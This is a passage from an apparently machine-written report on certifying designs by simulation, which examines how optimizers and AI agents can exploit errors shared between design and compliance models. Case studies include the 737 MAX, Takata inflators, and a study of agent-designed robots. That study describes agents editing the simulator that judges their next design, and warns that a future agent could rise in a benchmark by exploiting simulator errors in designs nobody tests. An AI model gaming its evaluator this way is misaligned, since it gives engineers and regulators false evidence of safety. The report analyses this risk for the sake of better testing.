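Using the same simulation tools for design and certification is normal practice. Doeland told Button that aircraft makers use the tools in design, build up experience with them and then use them in certification where regulators permit it. Waas describes engineers optimizing parts with the same type of structural software that he would like to see used in virtual certification tests. Neither of them reports an aircraft that failed for this reason, and familiarity with a tool does help engineers find its faults. But their experience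 comes mainly from designs that people chose, and an optimizer may look for designs where nobody has used the tool before. Markus Fischer of DLR sees the ability to go to "the corners of the envelope" as an advantage of virtual work, and adds that engineers still have to decide at which step to test something physically.

The gamed share of releases can rise sharply even if the two models share only some of their errors. In the earlier table, when half of the submitted designs are gamed and an independent check passes 1% of those, about 1% of releases are gamed. Suppose instead that one gamed design in five exploits an error that the compliance model shares, and that all of these pass. The false pass rate rises to about 21%, and the gamed share of releases to 18%. If the compliance model shares every error, all the gamed designs pass and make up 51% of releases. That is slightly more than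 the 50% of submissions that were gamed, because the check now rejects only good designs.

Validating models against tests limits this damage, but perhaps less than the agreed tolerances suggest. If a model understates strain by 10% and computes a part's strain as 80% of the allowable value, the true strain is about 89%, so the part is safe. The part would exceed the limit only if the model understated strain by more than 20%. A model that stayed within its 10% tolerance on ordinary parts might still make an error that large on an unusual part whose shape the tests never covered. An optimizer that minimizes weight is also likely to stop just below 80% if it treats EASA's example threshold as a limit, and the design would then never trigger the additional test. EASA advises makers who want to remove safety margins or reduce testing to pay more attention to the model's uncertainties.

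Engineers often also use models to choose the test conditions. EASA describes manufacturers using simulation to find the critical load cases, testing those, and covering the rest by analysis. If the model wrongly shows a load to be harmless, that load may never be tested, like the vibration in the earlier seat bracket example.

A learned surrogate can share errors with design tools less visibly. EASA's *MODEL-SI Final dissemination event* (2024) describes how a Swiss university trained neural networks to predict the aerodynamic forces on vertical take-off aircraft. The most detailed flow simulations with rotating rotors required too much computation to build a database, so the team used simpler solvers. It had the impression that developers of these aircraft use similar solvers for design. The best network had an average error of about 3%, but this does not measure errors its training data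 share with the design tools. The team concluded that such models need to become more reliable before they can be used in certification, and suggested using several methods as a safeguard. That helps only if the methods model the physics differently, for instance in how they treat turbulence.

A better safeguard is to test the optimized design itself and compare the measured strains with the predicted ones. The FAA asks makers to investigate disagreement between test and analysis whether or not the specimen breaks early. A bracket that survives its test with 25% more strain than predicted has passed, but the mismatch suggests the optimizer may have exploited the model. A list of tests should therefore name the model the optimizer used, the model behind the compliance evidence, and any measurements on the final design that could distinguish between the two.

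### Changes made after approval

An entry in the list is valid only for the version the maker tested. Products change after approval, so someone has to decide which changes need a new test.

Garcia includes repainting an aircraft's control surface among the modifications that typically require a new flutter assessment, because paint adds mass. A change in one place can also affect vibration in a distant part of the structure. EASA warns in its modelling proposal that minor changes accumulate, and asks makers to investigate their combined effect. If ten successive revisions each raise the stress in a part by 2%, the total increase is 22%, though each revision looks negligible compared with the one before. An optimizer that keeps improving an approved product could produce such a series quickly. The assessor should therefore compare the current design with the last version that was physically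 tested.

Software makes changes cheaper and more frequent. Under UN Regulation No. 156, which applies in the European Union, a car maker must assess whether an update affects an approved system and, if it does, go back to the approval authority. In the US, a car maker needs no prior approval. For medical devices, the FDA can authorize a plan that describes future changes and how the maker will test them. The maker can then make those changes without a new submission if it follows the plan. The list should specify which updates to each of these products require tests on the complete device or vehicle, and who decides.

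### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX passed an assessment that left out the conditions that mattered. Its flaw did not come from an optimizer or a gamed score, but a gamed design with a similar flaw could have passed in the same way.

The MAX was derived from an older 737 but had larger engines, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the airflow. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that this angle was too high. If the pilots countered the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again after five seconds.

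Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), pilots flew the failure in an engineering simulator, where Boeing made the tail move as MCAS would move it. The NTSB found that these sessions did not simulate any specific cause, such as a faulty sensor. The pilots therefore did not experience a faulty sensor's other effects, including warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed and a control column that shook to signal a stall.

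Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognize the movement, act immediately to relieve the forces on the controls, and follow the memorized procedure for a runaway tail. These assumptions were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance, and Boeing used them across all its models. On this basis it classed the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". This classification set the safety requirements that the system had to meet.

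On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 20° higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered most of these movements but not the last few, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after its left sensor read about 59° higher than the right, killing 157 people. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had landed it safely with the same fault, but only after MCAS activated several times, and the captain switched the automatic system back on once before disconnecting it for the rest of the flight. The pilots did not respond as the safety assessment assumed on any of the three flights. Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, pointed out that they had faced multiple alarms and alerts at once.

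Boeing also changed MCAS during development, first intending it for higher speeds and later extending it to low speeds. After a revision in March 2016, pilots repeated the assessment in a motion simulator, and Boeing kept the "major" classification. In court documents from January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived an FAA group about the extension to low speeds. The group, which sets pilot training requirements, finished its work still believing that MCAS operated only in a rare high-speed manoeuvre, and it removed MCAS from its report on training. A jury later acquitted the one pilot whom prosecutors charged.

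An assessor who saw only the name of a test and the word "passed" would have learned none of this. The entry for MCAS would have had to state which version each group assessed, what caused the simulated failure, and which pilot responses Boeing had measured and which it had only assumed. The first two safety issues listed in the FAA's (2021) summary of its review of the redesigned aircraft were the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands. Test pilots would probably have encountered both in a simulator session that began with a faulty sensor.

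## Measuring what physical tests catch and what failed tests cost

The direct way to find out how many designs that look good in simulation will fail on real hardware is to build them and count the failures. A list of tests cannot provide that number. In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) made such a count at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), using small robots that AI agents had designed.

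The agents were Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each had to design robots from a stock of about 3,000 construction-brick parts, including motors, gears and wheels. Each robot had to cross one of ten obstacles, such as a ramp, wall, seesaw or rope, at one of three difficulty levels. The agent also wrote a program that set the motor speeds at fixed times. The robots had no sensors, so they could not correct errors while moving.

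An agent could run 30 simulations for each task. If none succeeded, the agent got 30 more and could add a 3D-printed part of its own design. To pass, the simulated robot had to reach the goal in time and stay upright there for five seconds. It had to do this from the normal start, from a start 1 mm to the side, and with its commands delayed by 50 milliseconds. Agents passed 98% of the tasks at the easiest level and 48% at the hardest. Random search and a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates earlier designs, passed none with the same 30 simulations.

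The researchers then built the passing designs by hand and ran them on a physical copy of the course without changing their programs. A robot passed the physical test if it succeeded within three tries.

### The first simulator

Before the main study, Nehme and colleagues set up a simulator from public data on the parts and from their own estimates. They built 15 robots that passed in simulation, but none crossed the real course in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, joints pulled apart, gears moved out of mesh and loads shifted. One estimate put a connecting pin's resistance to turning at 24.5 newton-millimetres, more than five times the real value of 4.5.

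The course worked as the physical gate that the argument requires, stopping all 15 designs. But a maker in this position would have had nothing to release, and more tests of the same kind would only have produced more failures until the simulator improved.

Robot researchers have dealt with this problem since the 1990s. They often vary friction, mass and other uncertain quantities at random during simulation, so that a robot's controller cannot depend on one particular value. In *DrEureka* (2024), a language model chose how widely to vary these quantities. Nehme and colleagues point out that such methods usually adjust the simulation of one fixed robot. When a search produces new robot designs, the simulator must also be accurate for designs that did not exist when the researchers adjusted it.

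An agent, Opus 5.5, was given the job of correcting the simulator. It asked for simple measurements, and people made them by tilting the course boards until a brick slid or hanging weights from a joint until it gave way. The agent then compared videos of real runs with simulated ones and added effects the simulator had left out, including joints that peel apart, chains that skip teeth and a battery that weakens under load. It kept a change only if the change reproduced the outcomes in one set of videos and also held for a second, smaller set. This stage used 26 robots and took about 27 hours of building and testing.

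The four agents then designed new robots in the corrected simulator, with the following results.

| Level | Simulated passes tested | Crossed the real course | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 39 | 30 | 77% |
| 2 | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| 3 (hardest) | 19 | 8 | 42% |
| All | 86 | 57 | 66% |

The sim-to-real gap was therefore 34% overall and 27% on the two easier levels together.

### Why a simulator can be right 92% of the time and still pass many bad designs

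The corrected simulator agreed with reality on 35 of 38 filmed runs (92%), but physical tests confirmed only 66% of its passes on new designs. One reason for the gap is that the agent had used most of the 38 runs to make its corrections. The simulator got nine of the other ten right, but those runs had influenced which changes the agent kept.

A more general reason is that the two percentages measure different things. The 92% is the share of all predictions, whether of success or failure, that were correct. The 66% covers only designs that the simulator passed, and it depends on how many bad designs the simulator was given. Suppose agents try 1,000 designs, of which 144 would actually cross, and the simulator is right 92% of the time about good and bad designs alike. It passes about 132 of the good designs and 68 of the 856 bad ones. Only 66% of the designs it passes are then good, although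 its accuracy is still 92%.

These numbers are invented to match the result, but they show that the drop from 92% to 66% could arise because most candidate designs were bad. The drop does not by itself prove that the agents exploited errors. The search adds to the effect, because the agent keeps changing a robot that the simulator correctly rejects but stops once the simulator passes one, even wrongly. The faulty design then goes to the workshop.

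Another part of the study tested the simulator without this selection. Each agent designed a single robot for all ten obstacles at the easiest level, and the researchers physically tested these four robots on every course, including the ones the robots had failed in simulation. The robots crossed 19 of 40 courses in simulation and 19 of 40 in reality, though not all the same ones. Two of the four did better in reality. With only four robots, the equal totals may be luck, but a simulator's errors can cancel out only when researchers also test the simulated failures.

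Designs that took longer to find also did worse on the real course. In the paper's task-by-task results, 54 of the 77 robots that passed within the first 30 simulations crossed it (70%), compared with three of the nine that needed more simulations and a printed part. This fits the earlier warning that a design found after many failures deserves less trust. However, six of those nine robots were for the hardest level, where robots failed more often anyway.

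### How much of the gap comes from gaming

A robot can fail because the simulator was wrong or because someone made a small mistake when building it. Nehme and colleagues list causes of both kinds, including inaccurate models of the course, structures that flex, drivetrains assembled too tightly and parts that work loose. They built each design only once and did not count how many failures came from errors the agents had exploited.

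Under the formula from the second section, the estimated share of gamed designs depends on how often good designs fail for ordinary reasons. With a 34% failure rate and a 1% false pass rate, about 30% of the submitted designs were gamed if ordinary causes fail 5% of good designs. If ordinary causes fail 20% of good designs, the gamed share falls to about 17%. If they fail a third, there may have been almost no gaming.

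An engineer could narrow this range by building a second copy of each failed design. If the second copy works, the first was probably assembled poorly. If both copies fail at the same point, a simulator error is a more likely cause, and the engineer can then check whether the design depended on that error.

The study also put only moderate pressure on the simulator. Its instructions told agents that people would build the robots, that batteries and tyre grip would vary, and that designs should work repeatedly in the real world. Agents used 3,538 simulations to find passing designs, then 11,689 to make their robots as light or as fast as possible. The typical lightest version weighed between 52% and 70% of the original, depending on the agent. Such designs have less margin and are more likely to depend on a simulator error, but the researchers did not systematically build them. They made an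 exception and filmed one lightened robot, which failed. However, robots with fewer pieces crossed more often in the main study, so lighter designs might not do worse in every respect.

The study does not measure the false pass rate because the course is both the test and the final use, so a robot that crosses it counts as good by definition. To estimate this rate, researchers would have to keep using the robots that passed, for example by running each one a hundred times or on a course with slightly different dimensions, and count how many turned out to be bad.

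Under the three-try rule, a robot passed if it succeeded at least once, so a robot that crosses only 30% of the time would have a 66% chance of passing. Most of the robots that passed seem to have been better than that. On the two easier levels, 127 of 188 tries succeeded, all by the 49 robots that passed. If no robot had more than three tries, those 49 together must have succeeded in between 86% and 95% of their tries. A rule that required success every time would have passed between 29 and 45 of the 67 robots, or 43–67% instead of 73%. A failure rate of 5–14% per run may be acceptable for a research robot, but it would be far too high for a car's brakes.

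### What redesign added

Nehme and colleagues sent each failure on the two easier levels back to the agent that had designed the robot. The agent compared the video with the simulation and recorded where the two diverged and whether it attributed the failure to the design, the simulator or the assembly. It could then edit its own copy of the simulator before designing a new robot. In one case, a robot designed by Opus 5.5 had spoked wheels that climbed a ridge in simulation but spun against it in the physical test. Opus 5.5 lowered the simulated friction between hard plastic and the ridge from 0.39 to 0.30, and the simulated robot then failed too. Opus 5.5's next design used driven, leg-like wheels and crossed the real course.

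An agent that edits its simulator is also editing the judge of its next design, so the researchers set limits:

- The agent could change at most two parameters, add one and alter 150 lines of code.
- It had to support each change with evidence from the video.
- The change could not refer to a particular course, design or named part, and results had to stay the same when an automatic check removed the names.
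- The old design had to fail in the edited simulator as it had in reality.
- The edited simulator could take at most twice as long to run, and the agent could use it only for that redesign.

These rules stop an agent from writing an exception for the robot that failed, but they do not show that the agent found the right cause. Too little friction, a weaker motor or a heavier robot might each explain the same stalled wheel, and nobody checked the edited simulators against other filmed runs. As a partial safeguard, agents could declare a range for values they were unsure of. The new design then had to pass at least three of five simulations that varied these values, the motors' speed and torque, and the starting positions of wheels or legs.

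Redesign reduced the number of failures from 18 to five and raised the share of robots that crossed from 73% to 93%. A second, equally good attempt would produce the same gain without any learning, because if each attempt has a 73% chance of success, the chance that at least one of two succeeds is 93%. The agents may still have learned something, since the tasks they had failed were probably harder than average, and without learning they would then be expected to succeed on fewer than 73% of them. To find out whether the agents learned from the videos, the researchers would have needed a comparison group that redesigned its robots without seeing them.

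Nehme and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to redesigning after watching a failure, but they did not measure how much the simulator edits contributed. Of the four accepted edits the paper describes, only the ridge correction was followed by a redesign that crossed the real course. The redesigns that followed the other three failed again, one on a wall and two on rope tasks. Four cases are too few to show that the edits were useless, but they do show that a simulator can reproduce one failure and still be wrong about the next robot.

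The 93% also comes from retesting robots on the same course where their agents had watched them fail. It measures how well agents recover from a known failure and does not predict how their next designs would perform on a new obstacle.

### Counting the waste

Building and testing all 135 robots in the study took an estimated 240 hours. The robots for the main tests took about 1.8 hours each, so the 29 that failed accounted for roughly 52 hours. That is a modest amount of time for stopping every one of them, and the agents could work from the films of the failed robots. In this case, the harm from gaming, or from whatever else made the robots fail, was mostly wasted effort.

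The waste can be much larger when a search favours designs that the next check cannot handle. In *WingBench*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had optimizers and AI agents design aircraft wings for speeds just below that of sound. A surrogate model estimated each wing's lift-to-drag ratio in about a second. The searches could also request up to 32 detailed flow simulations, which averaged about 30 processor-core hours each. Across the study, 4,009 of 6,629 requests for a detailed simulation (60%) returned no score.

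These failures happened in software, since nobody built a wing. The software must divide the air around the wing into a mesh of small cells before it can compute the flow. About two-thirds of the failures occurred at this step, because the program stopped without a valid mesh or rejected the mesh as too poor. Most of the rest were flow calculations that crashed or ran out of time.

The software worked well on ordinary wings, meshing 999 of 1,000 shapes whose flow had already been simulated successfully elsewhere. However, the searches moved towards unusual shapes, and the surrogate often predicted strong performance where the detailed simulation was unreliable. Yang and colleagues could not easily predict these failures. They trained standard classifiers on past failures and measured how well each could rank a failing wing above a working one, where guessing scores 0.5. The classifiers scored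 0.65–0.71 on data like their training data, but 0.41–0.75 on wings the optimizers had proposed.

A missing score does not mean a wing was bad. When Yang and colleagues increased the number of cell layers in the mesh from 81 to 129, the program produced meshes for 605 of 1,913 shapes that had failed before. Nobody has computed the flow around those wings, so some of them might be good. A physical laboratory has a similar problem when a specimen does not fit the test rig, because the attempt still costs money but nobody learns whether the design works.

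Searches wasted far fewer simulation requests when they used earlier results to guide what they proposed next. One method ranked wings by surrogate score and sent the top 32 for detailed simulation without learning from the results. At medium lift, 26% of its requests returned a score, compared with 77% for a method that used each result to guide its next proposal. A method that used the results only to reorder a fixed set of wings reached 27%, because the set contained many shapes with the same problem.

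At medium lift, the method that ignored feedback produced a usable recommendation in only four of ten searches, while the adaptive method did so in all ten. An engineer who looked only at the successful wings would have missed this difference, because those from the method that ignored feedback had an average lift-to-drag ratio of about 33.2, slightly better than the adaptive method's 33.0.

Failures can also become more common as designs improve. At high lift, 85% of an AI agent's first four requests returned a score, compared with 62.5% of its first 16. Over the same period, the average score of the best wings it had found rose from 27.8 to 29.8. This is consistent with the agent trying riskier designs while keeping its best result so far, in which case the extra failures came from the same risk-taking that produced better wings.

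Failed requests often use less computing time than successful ones because the program may stop before the long flow calculation begins. The method that ignored feedback used about 15 core-hours per recorded evaluation, while the adaptive method used about 37. Failed hardware designs also require less testing when engineers can run a simple test first. For example, a bracket that breaks in a pull test doesn't need time on the vibration rig.

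### Retesting the design that the optimizer chose

Engineers can reduce the waste by checking a surrogate's predictions for the designs the optimizer ranks highest, then retraining it on the results. Yeh (2026), in *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design*, tried this on power modules, the components that switch large currents in electric vehicles. Heat makes their layers of copper, ceramic and solder expand by different amounts, which bends the module and can crack the ceramic. The optimizer set three layer thicknesses and selected one of four ceramics.

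Yeh ran 60 detailed simulations, trained the surrogates on 48 of them and used several optimizers to search for designs. Many of the designs the optimizers chose had at least one layer close to the thinnest or thickest permitted value, where there were few training examples. For the designs with the lowest predicted ceramic stress, the surrogate gave about 9.6 megapascals, lower than the 10.55 of the best of the original 60 designs. Detailed simulation gave about 12.9, so the surrogate had understated the stress by 26% and these designs were not an improvement.

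After Yeh added 13 retested designs to the training data, the errors in predicted stress for the new search's best compromise designs were 1–3%, down from 13–17%. For the designs with the lowest predicted stress, the error fell from 26% to about 10%, and another round of retesting hardly changed it. No retested design had a lower ceramic stress than the best of the original 60. The optimizers did find a slightly flatter module, and the surrogate's bending predictions had an average error of only 0.5% from the start.

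Each retest took about 2.9 hours of simulation, so all 23 took roughly 67 hours, compared with 174 for the original 60. That was a reasonable amount of time to spend finding out that the promised reduction in stress was false, especially if the alternative was to manufacture the modules.

However, these retests compared one model with another, and Yeh had no measurements of the optimized designs. On the reference module, the detailed simulation differed from measured bending by 15–34%, depending on the manufacturing stage. Using a finer mesh also changed its computed ceramic stress by between −16% and +15% on four designs, so the remaining 10% error may come from the surrogate, the detailed simulation or both. Retesting in simulation cannot remove errors that the surrogate shares with the detailed simulation.

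### When cost creates pressure to test less

Faster design makes physical testing a larger share of development time. MIT News' *Can AI build a jet engine?* (2026) describes a competition in which students had four weeks to design, build and test a small jet engine with AI's help. They also tested a scaled-down combustor, the part that burns the fuel, to show that their designs were safe. The winning team ran its engine successfully. Zoltan Spakovszky, who directs MIT's Gas Turbine Laboratory, concluded that AI could substantially speed up the work but that manufacturing "remained the fundamental rate-limiting step".

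A student competition is weak evidence of costs in industry, but the same arithmetic applies more widely. Suppose designing a part takes six weeks, and building and testing it takes four. If AI cuts the design work to one week, the project shrinks from ten weeks to five, but building and testing take up 80% of the time instead of 40%. A manager who wants to save more time will try to shorten building and testing next. Supporters of certification by analysis already cite the cost and duration of physical tests in its favor.

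Skipping a test saves the maker money only if the test costs more than the losses it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a test costs 1 unit, each released gamed design costs the maker 20, and the test catches 99% of gamed designs. Testing every submission then saves money if more than about 5% are gamed, ignoring the cost of good designs that fail by mistake. A maker that bears the full loss therefore has more reason to test when its optimizer produces more gamed designs.

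The incentive to test weakens when somebody else bears the loss. If customers or insurers pay nine-tenths of it, a released gamed design costs the maker only 2 units, and testing saves the maker money only if more than half of the submissions are gamed. Damage that appears years later can similarly weaken the incentive for a manager whose budget covers only this year.

A maker may also skip tests because it underestimates the gamed share. An engineer who knows that a simulator is right 92% of the time might expect about 8% of the designs it passes to fail, but the real figure could be 34%, as it was for the robots. The engineer would learn the true figure only by building and testing some of the designs, so each skipped test leaves less evidence of it.

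Research has the same problem on a smaller scale. The four agents in *RoboBuilder* produced up to 186 lightest and fastest designs. At 1.8 hours each, building them all would have taken about 330 hours, longer than the entire study. The benchmark's main ranking gives half its weight to these designs and takes their scores from the simulator. A future agent could therefore rise in the ranking by exploiting a simulator error in designs that nobody physically tests.

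A maker can also test each design less without cancelling any test. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 hours a year on its vibration rig and tests 100 designs for ten hours each. If a faster optimizer produces 400 designs a year and the laboratory tests them all, each gets two and a half hours. A bracket that cracks after four hours would have failed before but now passes a test with the same name. An assessor should therefore ask how many designs failed and how the hours and specimens per design have changed since the maker introduced the optimizer.

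## Finding the operating conditions that no test reproduces

A bracket that survives ten hours on a vibration rig still has to withstand years of vibration in an aircraft. Engineers use a model, such as a formula for how metal weakens under repeated loads, to predict from the ten-hour test how the bracket will hold up over those years.

An assessor can find the operating conditions that no test reproduces by listing the conditions the product will meet in service and comparing them with the test conditions. For each difference, the assessor identifies the model used to predict performance in service from the test results, which may be a formula, a simulation or just an assumption that the difference doesn't matter. The assessor then checks whether the optimizer used that model to search for designs. If it did, the test gives little protection where the conditions differ, because a design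 that exploits an error in the model can pass the test and fail in service.

For the aircraft-seat bracket, the comparison might look like this.

| In service | In the test | What bridges the difference | Did the optimizer search on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load in an emergency landing | The same load | Nothing needs to | Not applicable |
| 20 years of vibration | Ten hours of stronger vibration | A formula for metal fatigue | Yes, to compute the bracket's life |
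| Bolts that work loose | Bolts at the specified tightness | An assumption that bolts stay tight | Yes, the simulator held the joints rigid |
| Spilt drinks and cleaning fluid | No test | Experience with older brackets | No, but older brackets had thicker walls |

The landing test can catch a design that exploits an error in computed strength, although testing a few specimens reveals little about rare failures. A gamed design is most likely to get through with a weakness to vibration or loose bolts. Corrosion is also a weak point because the new bracket may be too thin for experience with older brackets to apply, even though the optimizer never used that experience in its search.

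### An environment that nobody can stage

NASA's Parker Solar Probe, launched in August 2018, carries a sensor called the Solar Probe Cup, which sits outside the heat shield and faces the Sun to collect charged particles. At the closest planned approach, sunlight is about 520 times as strong as at Earth's distance, according to *Environmental Testing of the Solar Probe Cup* (Wright, Schneider and colleagues, 2021).

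No laboratory could offer the whole of this environment, so the team reproduced parts of it in different places:

- Xenon lamps at the Smithsonian Astrophysical Observatory shone on the cup with somewhat less than 500 times normal sunlight, while a source to one side fired lithium ions at it.
- Ion and electron beams at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center imitated the solar wind. The team also heated a test model there to check that temperature did not affect the collector.
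- A vacuum chamber at Marshall heated the sensor with quartz lamps and cooled it with a cold plate, over several cycles, to create a steep temperature difference across it.
- A solar furnace in France heated samples of the materials, so that the team could measure how they absorb and emit heat at high temperatures.

The furnace concentrates a megawatt of sunlight on a vacuum chamber that contains a particle accelerator, according to the SWEAP instrument team's page *Taking the Plunge*. NASA (2018) reports that researchers had also heated a model of the cup to more than 3,000 °F (about 1,650 °C) with a plasma lamp.

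The team used a thermal model, refined with results from the xenon lamps, to account for the remaining differences. If an object loses heat only by radiation, its absolute temperature rises with the fourth root of the light it absorbs, so going from 500 to 520 times normal sunlight makes it about 1% hotter. Even if the lamps had reached only 400 times normal sunlight, the difference in temperature would have been about 7%.

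The riskier assumption is that heat, particles and steep temperature differences do no more damage together than separately. The team tested some combinations, but could test all three together at full strength only in flight. If an optimizer had shaped the cup by searching on the thermal model, the lamp tests could still have caught an error in how hot the cup gets, but not damage that occurs only when all three conditions coincide. The search would not have selected against shapes prone to that damage either.

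The flight path reduced the risk somewhat by bringing the probe closer to the Sun gradually. The first pass came no nearer than 35.67 solar radii and the closest planned pass was at 9.86, so sunlight would grow about 13 times stronger over 24 passes. Engineers could compare the sensor's behaviour with the model's predictions along the way. By late 2021 the probe had made nine passes without major problems, and Wright and colleagues reported that the cup was working as designed.

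### A test that policy rules out

The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon in a test since it began a moratorium in 1992. The directors of three weapons laboratories still have to tell the Secretary of Energy in writing every year whether the stockpile is safe, reliable and effective. They also say whether they think testing needs to resume, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

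In 2001 the laboratories began using quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). The agency that oversees the laboratories has endorsed QMU as its principal method of certifying warheads, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, by Goodwin and Juzaitis, describes the method, as does a review by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government. The JASON review uses the term "performance gates" for requirements on computed or measured quantities, not for the physical gates discussed in earlier sections.

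Engineers divide the weapon's operation into stages and ask what each stage needs in order to work. The margin (M) is the difference between a stage's expected performance and the minimum it needs. The uncertainty (U) covers possible errors in both figures. Engineers want M to be comfortably larger than U.

Suppose a stage needs at least 100 units of energy and the model predicts 130, so M is 30. If U is 15, the ratio M/U is 2, and the stage should work even if the errors are as large as the engineers think possible. If U is 40, the ratio is 0.75, and the stage might fail even though the model predicts success.

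The comparison is only as reliable as the estimate of U, which is difficult to make for an optimized design. Suppose engineers derived U = 15 from earlier designs that they could test, then let an optimizer save weight as long as M/U stayed at 1.5 or more. The optimizer stops at a predicted 122.5 units. If the model overrates this unusual design by 25 units, the true figure is 97.5 and the stage fails, even though the calculated M/U is 1.5. The assessor should ask which designs U came from and whether the new one resembles them.

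Existing warheads have an advantage here because their designs date from the years of explosive testing, so the model mainly has to cover ageing and replacement parts. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* calls the framework sound and valuable for assessing confidence in this stockpile, but adds that it does not replace existing assessment methods. The National Academies' *QMU and the RRW Program* covers the harder case of the planned Reliable Replacement Warhead, which was meant to make a return to underground testing less likely. A newly optimized product is closer to that case, and it often has no tested predecessor.

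### Compressing years into weeks

A laboratory that cannot wait for a product to age can try to make it age faster, usually by heating it. Many chemical processes speed up with temperature according to the Arrhenius formula. It gives an acceleration factor, the number of hours in service that one hour of testing represents:

acceleration factor = exp[(E / k) × (1/T_service − 1/T_test)]

E is the activation energy, in electronvolts (eV), of the process that causes the failure. A higher E means the process depends more strongly on temperature. Boltzmann's constant, k, is 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin, and both temperatures are in kelvins.

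Suppose an electronic part runs at 55 °C (328 K) in service and the laboratory tests it at 125 °C (398 K). If the activation energy is 0.7 eV, the test speeds up aging by a factor of about 78, so 1,000 hours of testing equal about 78,000 hours of service, or nearly nine years. If it is 0.3 eV, the factor is about 6.5, and the same test equals about 6,500 hours of service, or nine months.

A pass doesn't show which figure applies, because nothing has failed. If the part has always failed through a 0.7 eV process, the engineers will treat the 1,000-hour test at 125 °C as equivalent to 78,000 hours in service. Suppose an optimizer finds a layout that slows this process but allows another, with an activation energy of 0.3 eV, to destroy the part after 10,000 hours in service. At 125 °C the second process takes about 1,550 hours, so the part still passes the test. The maker then promises nearly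 nine years of service from a part that lasts about 14 months.

Testing more specimens for the same time does not help, because they all survive. To demonstrate 78,000 hours of service against a 0.3 eV process, the laboratory would have to run the test for about 12,000 hours, or more than 16 months.

Engineers can measure the activation energy by running parts to failure at two temperatures. But heat speeds up processes with high activation energies the most, so a hot test can hide a process that matters more in service. The table shows a part that either of two processes can destroy. The figures for 55 °C are invented, and the others are calculated from the formula.

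| Temperature | Hours until the 0.7 eV process destroys the part | Hours until the 0.3 eV process destroys it | Cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 °C | 1,300 | 3,100 | 0.7 eV process |
| 105 °C | 3,800 | 4,900 | 0.7 eV process |
| 85 °C | 12,600 | 8,200 | 0.3 eV process |
| 55 °C (service) | 100,000 | 20,000 | 0.3 eV process |

Tests at 125 °C and 105 °C would both end in the familiar failure. The engineers would correctly measure its activation energy as 0.7 eV and predict a life of 100,000 hours, which is five times too long. A test at 85 °C would reveal the other process, but only after about 11 months. Engineers testing an optimized part should therefore run some specimens closer to service temperature and cut open the ones that fail to see whether they failed in the expected way.

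### Takata's airbag inflators

Extra heat can even stop the process that makes a product fail. Around 2000, the parts supplier Takata began making a new family of airbag inflators, which burn a solid propellant to fill the airbag with gas in a crash. The main propellant contained ammonium nitrate, which is sensitive to moisture. After years in service, some inflators burst when they fired and threw steel fragments at the people in the car. Orbital ATK's *Takata Inflator Rupture Root Cause Summary Report* (2016), which ten carmakers commissioned, covers recalls of about 23 million inflators in the United States.

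The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked the chemist Harold Blomquist to review the investigations. His *Expert Report of Harold R. Blomquist, Ph.D* explains that moist air slowly entered the inflators through inadequate seals. Years of daily heating and cooling then enlarged the crystals in the damp propellant and opened pores between them. When an inflator fired, hot gas entered the pores and the propellant burned all at once instead of layer by layer. Pressure inside an inflator normally peaks at around 40 megapascals, but damaged propellant pushed it to 80–100, and the steel housing broke.

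Some early inflators also had manufacturing faults, but NHTSA's *Fact Sheet* (2016) reports that all the investigations found that the propellant degrades even without them. Blomquist found that the inflators without such faults appeared to have passed all acceptance tests and met the carmakers' specifications. The earliest rupture among them occurred about seven and a half years after manufacture.

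The tests did not reveal the problem. According to Takata (2016), one run of a typical humidity test moves only about a fortieth as much moisture into an inflator as engineers found in inflators returned from cars. The standard helium leak test detects paths through which pressure differences push gas. It does not detect diffusion driven by differences in humidity, which is how most of the moisture entered. Takata had an interest in blaming the industry's standard methods, but Blomquist also questions the leak test, because all of these inflators had passed it.

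According to Blomquist, the hot phase of the inflators' temperature test dried the propellant, and the cold phase drew in air with very little moisture. More cycles or a higher temperature would have made the test look more severe while keeping the propellant dry and safe. A comparison of service and test conditions therefore has to cover combinations of conditions. The inflators had been tested under heat, humidity and temperature cycles, but not through years of temperature cycles while damp.

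Measurements on inflators a few years old would not have given much warning either. A second propellant, which helps ignite the main one, absorbed moisture first and protected the main propellant for years. Takata found that peak pressure fell slightly as the main propellant began to deteriorate, then rose suddenly beyond a threshold. An engineer who extrapolated from the early trend would have predicted that old inflators would fire slightly more gently than new ones.

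Service conditions also varied more than a single test could cover. Orbital ATK reports that among inflators returned from one car model in Florida, 8.3% of those from Miami-Dade County failed in tests, compared with 1.6% from Duval County in the north of the state. Failure rates for inflators of the same design also differed between car models, with 2.9% failing from one model and none of the 9,264 from another. Differences in age may explain part of this, but Takata also measured different peak temperatures in different cars under the same weather.

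After the failures, the engineering firm Exponent built a model of how moisture moves in and out of an inflator. For one inflator type, it predicted that propellant would reach a dangerous state after 8.3 years in Miami and 9.0 in Houston. The first ruptures in that humid region appeared in the ninth year. The prediction was sensitive to how damp the propellant was when new. Raising the assumed maximum moisture from 0.05% of the propellant's weight to 0.12%, an earlier manufacturing limit, shortened the predicted times to 6.4 and 7.6 years. Blomquist drew on this model to estimate that inflators become dangerous after six to 25 years, depending on climate.

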